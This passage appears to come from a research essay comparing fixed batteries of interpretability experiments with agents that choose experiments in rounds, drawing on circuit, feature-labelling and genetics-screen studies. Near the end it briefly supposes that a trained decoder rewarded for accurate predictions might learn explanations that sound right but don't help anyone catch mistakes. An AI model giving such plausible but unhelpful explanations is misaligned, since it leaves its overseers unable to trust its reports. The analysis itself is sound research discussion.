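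Running on Claude, HyVE saw that head 16.1 attends mostly to C and hypothesised that it was a main carrier. Ablating it caused no drop in accuracy, so the agent rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that 16.1 was a backup for 15.3 and 15.31, removed all three together, and found a further drop in accuracy. The researchers' own measurements on 99 sums that the model normally gets right show the same pattern:

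| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 15.3 | 75% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12% |

The agent had no specific rule to try this combination. Its prompt includes the components it has already explained, which would help it find other heads that carry C. This is the same kind of experiment as conditional co-ablation, with the agent choosing the primary set from its own explanations.

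A fixed battery could also have included this experiment, because the circuit was so small. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten components on 99 sums takes 101,376 short runs, which is practical for a model of this size. A script could use far fewer runs by grouping the heads according to which number they attend to, then removing each group in every combination. The agent's advantage was that nobody had to anticipate backup heads in advance. That supports the invention reading of "require", but only for an experimenter who hadn't heard of backup heads. Claude's training data may well have included descriptions of them.

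The same case study shows how much the descriptions depend on the agent's judgement. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini, which had the highest task score on the small circuits, had only one correct and seven wrong, because it often mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause. This mistake is easy to make with one late MLP layer. Under the logit lens, the correct sum is among the layer's top five output tokens on 39% of the prompts, but ablating the layer doesn't reduce accuracy. The simplest fixed battery, which ablates each component once, would include that ablation.

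### Explaining single features

Some researchers study features instead of heads or MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Nobody decides beforehand what a feature should represent, so researchers label it afterward, usually by showing a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and asking for a description in a single pass.

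Other systems test the description before accepting it. MAIA (2024), an early example, is an agent that designs experiments and creates images to work out what parts of a vision model respond to. FIND (2023), a benchmark from some of the same researchers, scores descriptions of black-box functions. Experiments in this kind of work mostly vary the input and record how strongly a feature or function responds, so they show what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the model's answer.

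*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares an iterative explainer of this kind with a single pass. SAGE uses GPT-5 to write four possible explanations of a feature from the ten texts that activate it most. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. The single-pass baseline, from the feature library Neuronpedia, also used GPT-5 and the same ten texts.

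The researchers tested ten features per layer, in four layers of each of three models, using two measures. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the explanation alone, and the score is the share that activate the feature to at least half of its highest level in the original texts. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a model predicts from the explanation. Averaged over the twelve layers, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71.

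SAGE's larger gain is in generative accuracy, which measures whether sentences written from an explanation activate the feature. This measure most resembles SAGE's own procedure, which is to write sentences, check whether they activate the feature, and keep the explanations that work. SAGE also had more data, because the baseline had no data on how the feature responded to any test sentence. The results show that such responses are useful, but not that a system has to collect them one round at a time.

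For one feature in the model Qwen3 4B, the single-pass label was English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found that the feature did not activate on either, and narrowed the description to "can't". Testing every feature on a list of contractions would make little sense, so this experiment depends on a first guess, but it needs only one extra round. A script could ask a language model for a label and 20 near misses, run them all together, and then ask for a corrected label.

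Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that revises its labels for up to four rounds. It tests each label on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, scores the label on seven measures, and uses the weakest scores to guide the next revision. The researchers then checked whether the original one-shot label or one of the revised labels ranked highest:

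| Model writing the labels | One-shot label ranked highest | A revised label ranked highest | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 63% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 79% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17% | 83% | 60 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves on the one-shot label, but they compared that single label with four revised ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised label would score highest 80% of the time by chance, which is almost exactly what happened with Gemini and Claude. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label scored highest more often than the revised label from any single round did.

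Chance may not explain the whole result, because revised versions of the same label tend to resemble each other. If all four revisions had nearly identical scores, they would count as roughly one competitor, and a revised label would come first by chance only about half the time. Comparing the one-shot label directly with the last revision would avoid this problem. Judging both on new measures would also help, since the system guided its revisions with the same seven measures used to score the labels.

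Revision can still help on individual features. For one feature, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge in discussions of technology. All four revised labels correctly described the texts as informal French, and they ranked above the original. For another feature, though, the one-shot label ranked above every revised label in the reported top five. In this study too, the one-shot labels were based only on strongly activating texts, so the revised labels had extra evidence from the tests as well as extra rounds.

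### What a fair comparison would need

Each comparison between a single pass and repeated testing used the same language model for both, but gave the system that tested repeatedly more evidence or a kind of evidence the other lacked. The gains from HyVE's validation stage and from SAGE are therefore harder to attribute to the order of the experiments. Haklay and colleagues' tie is more informative than it first appears, because the agent had extra experiments and still gained no consistent advantage.

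A fair comparison would keep the model, the tools and the number of experiments the same, and change only when the experimenter chooses them. Haklay and colleagues' agent made about 14 tool calls per component, so a test based on it could have four versions:

- **Standard battery:** a researcher writes 14 experiments that a script can run on any component, and the model explains the results.
- **Custom batch:** the model reads about the task and writes 14 experiments of its own before seeing any result.
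- **Sequential:** the model writes the same number of experiments over several rounds and sees the results of each round before planning the next.
- **Replay:** a fresh copy of the model receives all the results from a sequential run at once and explains them in a single pass.

If the sequential version did better than the custom batch, that would mean seeing earlier results helps the model choose better experiments or interpret them. The replay would help distinguish these two effects, because it uses the same experiments without the reasoning between rounds. If the custom batch did better than the standard battery, the benefit would come from fitting the experiments to the task, which doesn't require earlier results. None of these studies included the custom batch or the replay.

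The four versions would also need the same amount of reasoning and the same number of attempts to fix broken code. Otherwise, the sequential version could score higher only because the model did more reasoning, or score lower because its code failed more often. The circuits should be ones that the model hasn't read about, and the scores should reward correct details about each component instead of a match with one of a few published groups.

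AgenticInterpBench has known answers, and its circuits meet the requirement of being unfamiliar better than published circuits do. HyVE could serve as the sequential version. For the standard battery, a script could ablate each component and patch it in both directions between matched inputs, then give the model all the results along with the usual observations. Most of the circuits are so small that the script would need few runs. But with only about two components per circuit, the benchmark would rarely test whether an agent can discover backup components.

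## Do experimenters who are free to adapt use their earlier results?

A sequential design helps only if earlier results improve the choice of the next experiment. Researchers can test this by giving an experimenter false results, or none, and seeing whether its choices get worse. Haklay and colleagues did something similar in their noise test, which used explanations of a familiar circuit, but the larger tests come from genetics. Geneticists also disable parts of a network to learn what those parts do, and they have tried both fixed sets of experiments and AI agents that choose experiments in rounds.

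### Disabling every gene

Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes. In a genome-wide screen, researchers use the gene-editing technique CRISPR to disable or weaken each gene in separate cells, then measure an effect such as growth. A gene is a hit if disturbing it produces the effect they are looking for. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of hits in a typical screen at anywhere from a handful to a few thousand.

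Such a screen is a fixed battery of experiments, like ablating every attention head once. It can miss genes that have working backups, just as the ablations can miss heads that have them. To find those genes, researchers have to disable two at a time.

Yeast has only about 6,000 genes, so geneticists can test most pairs without guessing beforehand which will interact. In 2016, Costanzo and colleagues published a map based on more than 23 million double mutants. They compared each one's growth with what they expected from the two single mutants. About 550,000 pairs grew worse than expected and about 350,000 grew better. The pairs that grew worse tended to have related functions, as a component and its backup do.

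Human genes form about 180 million pairs, so screens of human cells test only some of them. One screen that Roohani and colleagues used knocked down 100,576 pairs in leukaemia cells.

### Choosing genes in rounds

Testing every gene is often impractical when the measurement is elaborate and researchers can't take it on many genes at once. Roohani and colleagues built BioDiscoveryAgent for such cases. In each round, a language model reads a description of the experiment and the results so far, then picks 128 genes to test next. Five rounds cover 640 genes, or about 3.5% of the total.

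When the agent chooses a gene to test, a program looks up the result in a completed genome-wide screen, so the test involves no new laboratory work. The agent therefore can't discover anything that this fixed battery of tests missed, and the comparison only measures how many hits it finds with far fewer tests.

Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the agent found on average 21% more hits across six datasets than the best conventional method for each. In a screen for genes that affect interferon-gamma, an immune signal, it found 9.5% of the hits, compared with 8.8% for the best conventional method and 3.7% for random selection. When it chose 160 of 100,576 gene pairs, it found 40 hits on average, while random selection found 16.

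A language model could do this from its knowledge of biology, without using the results. To check, Roohani and colleagues ran the agent on the interferon-gamma screen for 30 rounds of 32 genes, sometimes withholding the results and sometimes withholding the purpose of the experiment. The agent did best when it had both. The version that knew only the purpose did better in early rounds than the version that saw only the results, but the results-only version eventually overtook it.

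### Shuffling the results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, used a harsher control. They ran the same agent for five rounds of 128 genes but randomly reassigned the outcomes among the genes it had tested, so a real hit might appear as a miss. An agent that relied on its results should have done worse. These are the average numbers of hits over five runs, with true results first and shuffled results second:

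| Screen | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleukin-2 | 39.4 / 37.0 | 33.2 / 29.0 | 59.4 / 57.6 |
| Interferon-gamma | 44.0 / 51.0 | 26.2 / 32.4 | 78.8 / 79.4 |
| T cells resisting tumour signals | 32.4 / 31.6 | 27.2 / 29.0 | 43.8 / 42.0 |
| Tau protein | 23.2 / 30.8 | 26.4 / 24.2 | 31.6 / 33.8 |
| Tau protein, "Down" version | 43.6 / 45.0 | 26.0 / 35.4 | 51.8 / 57.6 |

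The agent found more hits with shuffled results than with unshuffled ones in nine of the 15 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these models choose genes from prior knowledge and don't adapt.

The results from the two small models are weak evidence for this. Picking 640 genes at random would find about 33 hits in most of these screens, and Llama and Qwen often did no better than that, so false results could not have lowered their hit counts much. Claude's result is more informative because, on interferon-gamma, Claude found more than twice as many hits as random selection would, and just as many when the results were false.

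The true results did contain useful information. Gupta and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a gene's effect from those of similar genes. It measured similarity using the language model's internal representations and found 148 interleukin-2 hits, against 59 for the Claude agent. But it found only 23 interferon-gamma hits, so it was not reliably better. Linear UCB, a simpler method that favours genes with high or uncertain predicted effects, found more than 70 interferon-gamma hits. At least one of the two methods beat the agent on each of the five screens when the agent used Qwen, and on four when it used Llama.

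### Where results did help

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the shuffling test with newer models and got the opposite result. An agent searched about 8,000 gene knockouts for "hits", those that changed a given feature of a cell's appearance, such as the brightness of its nucleus. It chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the search ten times for each of ten features. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent found an average of 29.3 hits when given true results, 20.4 when given no results and 18.4 when given shuffled ones, compared with 11.0 for random selection.

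The benefit depended on the model. With Sonnet 4.5, true results raised the average only from 20.1 to 21.8, which could easily be chance. However, 45% of the genes that model proposed were not on the list of available genes. The program filled most of those places at random, so even good reasoning about the results would often have had no effect. Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake 9% of the time.

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Biology-in-the-loop*. They collected 1,389 CRISPR screens and held back 20 recent ones for testing. Each method chose 100 genes per round for ten rounds. The score, the enrichment factor, is the number of hits found divided by the number that random selection would find, with a penalty for invented genes and unfilled places. The researchers removed the outcomes rather than shuffling them, so the model saw which genes it had tested but not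 which were hits.

| Model | With outcomes | Without outcomes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 12% |

All five models did worse without outcomes, but they kept about 90% of their performance. Most of their success came from knowledge of genes and the purpose of the screen.

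Edwards and colleagues also trained a small transformer, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes. In the final stage of training, they rewarded it only for hits beyond those it would have found without being given any outcomes. In one test screen, AssayFormer found 24 hits among its first 300 genes. Its next batch of 100 contained 11 hits when it was given the outcomes for those 300 genes and seven when it wasn't.

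On its own, AssayFormer scored 4.83, about the same as the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 4.81. Language models start well and then level off, while AssayFormer starts lower and keeps improving. Letting Gemini choose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven raised the score to 5.67. AssayFormer follows a learned rule and doesn't write or test hypotheses, so its success supports rule-driven sequences more than judgement-driven ones.

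A fixed list of the genes that had most often been hits in past screens also did well. It scored 2.87, ahead of two adaptive methods that learned only from the current screen (2.59 and 2.41). However, 99% of the list's hits were genes that most cells need to survive, which reveal little about the biology of a particular screen.

### Why the studies disagree

Model strength probably explains part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues used older models, and Wainrib and colleagues saw a clear benefit only after a model upgrade. But strength doesn't explain all of it, because the weakest of the five models Edwards and colleagues tested lost the largest share of its score without access to outcomes.

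The prompts also differed. Wainrib and colleagues gave their agent a list of the most common opening letters in the names of the hits so far, and told it to try genes with similar names. Related genes often share a prefix, so the hint left the model with less to interpret. Testing a short script that follows the same rule would show how many of the extra hits it could find. Shuffling the results also makes the hint misleading, which could exaggerate the harm from false results. That can't account for the whole gap, though, because the agent also did much worse with no results at all.

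Gupta and colleagues' agent also had fewer rounds, so it could react to results only four times, compared with nine in the two later studies. Roohani and colleagues found that results did help over 30 small rounds, using the same model and screen on which Gupta and colleagues found no effect. However, they withheld the results instead of shuffling them, so the two findings aren't directly comparable. In theory, a second round can bring most of the saving, so four chances to react might have been enough for an agent that used them well.

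The studies' results may also conflict less than they seem to. Edwards and colleagues found that hiding outcomes lowers a model's score by 7 to 12%. Claude averaged 53 hits per screen in Gupta and colleagues' study, so a loss of that size would be four to six hits. Claude's averages in the true and shuffled conditions of that study differed by up to six hits, and five runs per condition could easily be too few to detect so small an effect. The study is therefore evidence against a large benefit, like the one with Sonnet 4.6, but not against a modest one.

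### Changing course without doing better

An agent can respond to its results without benefiting from them. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had a language model choose training settings for neural networks that predict physical systems. Part-way through a search, they swapped the past scores among the combinations of settings the model had already tried. The model's next proposal changed in all 18 searches, typically by the equivalent of one setting in twelve. They didn't continue the searches after the swap, so the test doesn't show whether reacting to the true scores improved the outcome. The model's first proposal, made before it had seen any scores, was already better than about 92% of randomly chosen combinations.

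Another test, in *FGSS-BO* (2026), did follow the search to its end. It partly shuffled the past outcomes in a search guided by a language model. Over six runs, the shuffled version made faster early progress and the unshuffled version finished slightly ahead, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, come closest to separating the effect of judgement from the effect of working in sequence. They replayed 36 sets of measurements on protein variants, revealing 96 measurements at the start and 96 more in each of six rounds. Claude Opus 5 could adjust the statistical model that predicted how well each variant works and the rule for choosing which variants to measure next. Its advice in every round did no detectably better than a single recommendation in the first round, although the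 data don't establish that the two are equally good.

Even with the single recommendation, the statistical model learned from each new batch and could use what it learned to choose the next one, so the experiments were not a fixed battery. This simpler kind of sequential experiment did seem to help. On a measure of how well the predictor identified the best unseen variants, written rules that used earlier results scored 0.380 to 0.384, compared with 0.349 for measuring variants at random. Letting Claude control the choice of variants scored 0.377.

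A policy trained for sequential work sometimes follows a fixed plan. *When Does Feedback Help?* (2026) examined a policy that chose pairs of electrical pulses for simulated experiments on cells. In the original task, it chose the same pair in all 1,200 runs, and hiding the response to the first pulse changed nothing. In a task designed to make that response useful, the policy adapted, but prediction improved only a tiny amount, and a rule with a single threshold reproduced the policy's choices.

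### A policy trained on simulated causes

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, report a much larger advantage for a trained experimenter. ACE uses a small language model to choose which variable in a simulated system to set, and to what value. A separate learner is given which variables affect which, and uses the data to estimate how they do so. ACE proposes four interventions, tests each on a copy of the learner, and runs the one that helps most. It is trained to prefer the better proposals.

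The main test system has five variables. The hardest to learn is X₃, which depends on two others:

X₂ = 2X₁ + 1

X₃ = 0.5X₁ − X₂ + sin(X₂)

Without interventions, X₁ and X₂ rise and fall together, so the learner can't tell which of them caused a change in X₃. Setting X₂ independently separates their effects.

After an average of 171 training episodes, ACE's median prediction error was 0.61. Its average error was higher, at 0.92, because one of its five runs went badly. With the same number of episodes, random choice had an average error of 2.06, and taking each variable in turn had 2.10. ACE's median error was therefore 70% lower than random choice's average, and its average error was 55% lower. When Cooper and Velasquez stopped training at 100 episodes, ACE's error was 2.36, so its advantage also depends on how long it trains.

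This advantage probably does not come from reacting to results. ACE clearly learned where to intervene. It made 99.8% of its interventions on X₁ and X₂, and did so consistently across runs. But a researcher who knew the wiring, as the learner did, could have planned from the start to concentrate on those two variables, and might have done as well. Cooper and Velasquez did not test such a plan. They did test a sequential method that always chose the intervention with the most uncertain outcome, and its error was 2.10, no better than the fixed methods. A method that tried four random proposals on a copy of the learner and ran the best one also had an error of 2.10.

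### From genes to attention heads

Choosing laboratory experiments well can save a lot of money and time. Roohani and colleagues kept most of their tests to five rounds because each extra round adds cost and unwanted variation between experiments. But *LLM-guided acquisition improves pathway-specific Perturb-seq design under experimental budgets* reports that common selection methods often do no better than random choice, although its own method, which uses a language model to rank a shortlist, did better.

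Running a neural network is fast and cheap, and repeating a run on the same input gives essentially the same result. GPT-2 small has about a tenth as many pairs of attention heads as the leukaemia screen had pairs of genes. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs. At the speed of Butler and colleagues' experiments on that model, testing every pair would take one GPU about 11 days. A sequential plan that avoided most of those runs would save days of computing rather than years of laboratory work. The saving is important for smaller components, since the same model has more than 450,000 MLP neurons and over 100 billion pairs of them.

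Short runs also make it easier to work in sequence, because a new round can begin within seconds. The agent may then be the main cost. Wainrib and colleagues paid about $1.50 in model fees for each search of 1,000 genes. That is negligible next to the cost of 1,000 laboratory tests, but it could exceed the cost of 1,000 short runs of GPT-2 small.

The genetics studies may understate the value of results because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about genes and can guess from a name like BRCA1 what a gene does. The label "head 9.9" in an unfamiliar model gives only the head's position. An agent without useful prior knowledge would depend more on its experiments, whether it saw the results round by round or all at once.

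The tasks also differ. Most of these studies count how many single genes an agent finds in a limited number of experiments, but the hard part of studying a neural network is choosing combinations of components and new inputs. The closest equivalent is picking gene pairs, and on that task Roohani and colleagues compared their agent only with random selection.

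## Can a fixed battery test an explanation nobody has thought of yet?

In the genetics studies, the agents chose genes from an existing list, and every test in a screen measured the same thing. Researchers who study a neural network have more to decide before their first run: the prompts, the counterfactual prompts, the metric and the unit of analysis, such as whole heads or single neurons. Early results can show that one of these choices was wrong, as when Wang and colleagues found that their first reference sentences had kept them from seeing the heads that detect a repeated name. This is the best argument for working in sequence, because it still applies when runs take almost no compute.

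### How much the set-up decides

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had set up their ablations the same way. They then remeasured the IOI circuit's faithfulness under several set-ups. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using average values for everything outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole components, the median score rose to well over 100%. The score fell when they used values from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit leaves out.

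A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging across prompts comes before or after the division by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5 = 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first.

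The kind of ablation can also change which circuit counts as correct. In a small Tracr model that computes the running fraction of "x"s, one attention head has a direct connection from the input but uses only the information it carries about each letter's position. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so the connection looks necessary. Replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Conmy and colleagues included the connection in their answer key but tested search methods that used replacement values from other inputs, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the kind of ablation and made every method search over connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

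Researchers don't need earlier results to guard against these problems. Two kinds of unit, two replacement values and two ways of treating token positions make eight set-ups, and a script can run them all. The right set-up depends on the question, so the results can't establish which one it is. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the components that determine that the answer is a name, and average values if it should include only those that select between the names.

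The metric is the easiest choice to correct later. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt, and found that the usual faithfulness score behaved erratically on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04, where the score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. It scored −0.16 on the counterfactual prompt, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives

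(0.10 − (−0.16)) / (−0.04 − (−0.16)) = 0.26/0.12 ≈ 2.2

which suggests that the circuit recovered more than twice the effect. In fact, it missed the model's score by 0.14, more than the whole gap of 0.12 between the two prompts. Wu and Barez's replacement metric divides the miss by the gap and subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum of 0, so this circuit scores 0.

A researcher who has saved the model's full output from every run can make this correction without rerunning anything, unless the method uses the metric during its search. With the corrected metric, ACDC would have cut different edges, and attribution patching would need a new backward pass.

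### Explanations that fail on other inputs

The wrong prompts are harder to correct for, because saved results can't show what the model does on a prompt nobody ran. In Pythia 160M's IOI circuit, earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token" head, but Haklay and colleagues' agent didn't consistently detect this behaviour. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

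The label may still be partly right, since 42% could be high compared with other heads. The researchers came to doubt it by following up an agent's odd results, but a fixed battery could have revealed the same problem with little computation. One run records the attention of every head, so 150 runs would have checked this label and every other claim about attention patterns in the model.

Averages hide some failures that are already in the data. The IOI circuit matches the full model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that its faithfulness varied so much between prompts that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

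*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the inputs on which the IOI circuit's output differs most from the full model's. Some of the worst had romantic contexts. Probably nobody would have listed romance as a variable at the start, but these sentences came from the original task, so finding the failures only required looking at the worst results as well as the average. Testing whether romance itself causes them would require new prompts that change the romantic wording and keep everything else the same.

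Changing the prompts can also cause the opposite error, making one mechanism look like several. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then its beginning again, and has to continue it. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with separate sets of rare, common and in-between words. Circuits for different sets overlapped slightly less than circuits extracted repeatedly for the same set. In the largest model, two circuits shared an average of 37% of their combined connections if they came from different sets and 39% if they came from the same set. The difference was statistically reliable and might suggest that the model handles rare words with a special mechanism.

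To test whether the connections that ACDC had selected for only one set of words were specialised, the researchers added them to a core that all the circuits shared. The connections improved accuracy on the other sets by 81 to 97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own set. Connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference there, so the methods can recognise separate mechanisms when they exist.

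These results also depended on whether the evaluation kept whole components or individual connections. Some evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. Compared with keeping only the selected connections, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

A researcher comparing only the lists of connections would have reached the wrong conclusion. The tests that corrected it use the extracted circuits, but these tests are templates, so a researcher could schedule them before extracting the first circuit. They run each of the 75 circuits on all five sets of words, for a total of 375 evaluations.

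### Disabling every transistor on a chip

A well-known warning about broad batteries comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers accordingly.

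An earlier team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring closely enough to simulate 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
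| All three | 1,560 |

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call some of the 186 Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, which the games use in different ways. The battery correctly showed which transistors each game needed to start, but almost nothing about how the chip works.

More data didn't solve the problem. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every transistor and wire. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they didn't directly set it. A statistical summary of all the activity revealed the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing, but not how the chip uses them.

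The main fault was in the questions, and Jonas and Kording's suggestions support this. They say the tests would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, or if they had controlled exactly which code it ran. They add that someone who knew processors contain adders could have looked for one.

A better battery could still have been fixed in advance. Suppose a researcher writes 50 short programs that each repeat one operation, such as adding two numbers, and runs each program once with each transistor disabled. The simulator handles 1,000 clock cycles per second, so if each program takes 100 cycles, the 175,500 runs would take about five hours. Comparing the numbers left in the chip's memory cells with those from an intact chip would show which transistors are necessary for addition.

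However, only someone who already suspected that the chip carries out separate instructions would write those programs. A researcher puzzled by the 186 transistors might have asked what one game does that the others don't, and written simpler programs to find out. The same researcher might also have disabled pairs of transistors and collected more results of the same kind. Jonas and Kording didn't try a second round, so their study shows that a large battery can fail but not that a sequence would have succeeded.

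Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary on Jonas and Kording's study, suggests that testing whole modules and then using the wiring diagram might produce a description that would satisfy an engineer. It adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether the brain has a similar hierarchy. Language-model researchers have the same difficulty, since heads and MLP layers are convenient units but not necessarily the right ones. They have one advantage over Jonas and Kording, because a pair of prompts that differ in a single fact isolates one operation much better than a video game does.

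### Writing a broader set of prompts

A large and varied set of prompts, written before any results, may already contain the test that a later explanation needs. Suppose a researcher lists 30 features that a sentence might have, such as whether it mentions a company, whether it is a question and whether a name appears twice. These features can be combined in more than a billion ways. But if a script generates 1,000 prompts and gives each feature a 50% chance of appearing in each prompt, about 250 prompts will have any given pair of features and about 125 any given three. The researcher can then check many explanations that nobody had in mind when the script ran, as long as they involve only a few features from the list.

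Wu and Barez's results give this approach some support. Finding a circuit for one prompt is difficult because irrelevant connections can score highly by chance and scores for single connections don't account for combinations. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits of 1,000 connections recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on a single IOI prompt. A circuit of the same size found using the whole dataset recovered about 65% of overall performance.

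One paper scored the connections on the original prompt and on nine rewordings of it, built a circuit from each set of scores, and kept the circuit that best matched the model on the original prompt. On MMLU questions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, circuits chosen this way averaged 0.6 on the paper's metric with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total. Circuits built from the original prompt's scores alone needed about 200,000 connections to reach the same average. None of the rewordings depended on how the model had responded, so a fixed set of prompts found circuits that the original prompt alone had not revealed, although every rewording asked the same question.

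A fixed battery's coverage still depends on who writes it. The IOI templates produced romantic sentences by accident, and *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* raises the question of what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb. A language model could generate hundreds of such variations in one batch, and it might generate better ones if it were given the sentences that went wrong. Nobody has compared generating variations with and without this feedback on the same budget.

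### Maps and decoders

Another reply is to measure so much at the start that few follow-up experiments remain. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive on any one prompt. For a single prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed so they can calculate each active feature's direct effect on later features without separate interventions. The resulting graph connects the input words to the answer. Researchers remove the weak links, interpret what is left, and test the main claims by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

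This puts most of the choices into one follow-up round, but the map has gaps. Wu and Barez object that transcoders often fail to reproduce the model's activations accurately, so a map may describe the transcoders better than it describes the model. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so the map can't explain why a head attended to one word instead of another. On the IOI task, that was the main thing to explain, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Each map also covers only one prompt, so a researcher still has to decide which other prompts to try.

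Trained decoders go further because they can answer new questions about old data. Barez describes several in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. To train LatentQA, researchers give a model prompts with known properties, such as an instruction to respond as Harry Potter, and save its activations. They then train a second language model to answer questions about those activations, such as which character the first model is playing. Activation Oracles extend the training to about a million examples. Predictive Concept Decoders must first reduce the activations to 16 concepts, so that a person can see what each answer relied on. With any of these decoders, a researcher could save activations and later ask a question about them that nobody had thought of during the run.

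Barez prefers to state hypotheses explicitly and test them, because a decoder rewarded for accurate predictions might learn to give explanations that sound right but don't help anyone catch a mistake. Barez gives the example of a medical model with a neuron that activates for a 72-year-old patient. The neuron might detect age or risk factors in general. If a hospital removed it to stop the model from discriminating by age, but it actually detected risk, the model would lose a legitimate part of its judgement.

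Barez would distinguish an age detector from a risk detector by testing a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. An age detector would respond only to the elderly patient, and a risk detector only to the young one. If the component responded to neither, it might require both old age and many risk factors, and the next test would be a patient with both.

A decoder might well output "age" if most of the elderly patients in its training data were also at high risk. Its output, like any other reading of activations, also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Barez still considers decoders complementary to hypothesis testing and includes one in the proposed system, arguing that researchers know which concepts it learned to recognise and can trust it to that extent. The system is a research plan, so no results yet show that explicit testing works better.

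Explicit testing also doesn't have to be sequential. Four patients cover every combination of age and risk, so a researcher who had thought of both properties could test all four at the start. Someone who had thought only of age would need a reason to think of risk, such as an unexpected response from one patient. Haklay and colleagues' agent could write prompts to look for such responses and the one-shot system could not, yet the two scored about the same.

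### When later tests fit noise

Choosing tests after seeing results carries its own risk, because a researcher who adjusts an explanation to fit one set of prompts may end up describing quirks of those prompts.

A researcher has 100 prompts, and a head responds strongly to half of them. The researcher has 49 guesses about what triggers the head, such as "the sentence mentions a place". Every guess is true of half the prompts, and none is related to the head's response. The number of prompts on which a guess agrees with the head's response will differ from 50 by about four on average.

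If the researcher keeps the best guess, it will agree on about 61 prompts. Any one guess has a probability of about 0.018 of doing at least that well by chance. With 49 guesses, a common correction divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by 49, giving about 0.001. The best guess correctly fails this stricter test.

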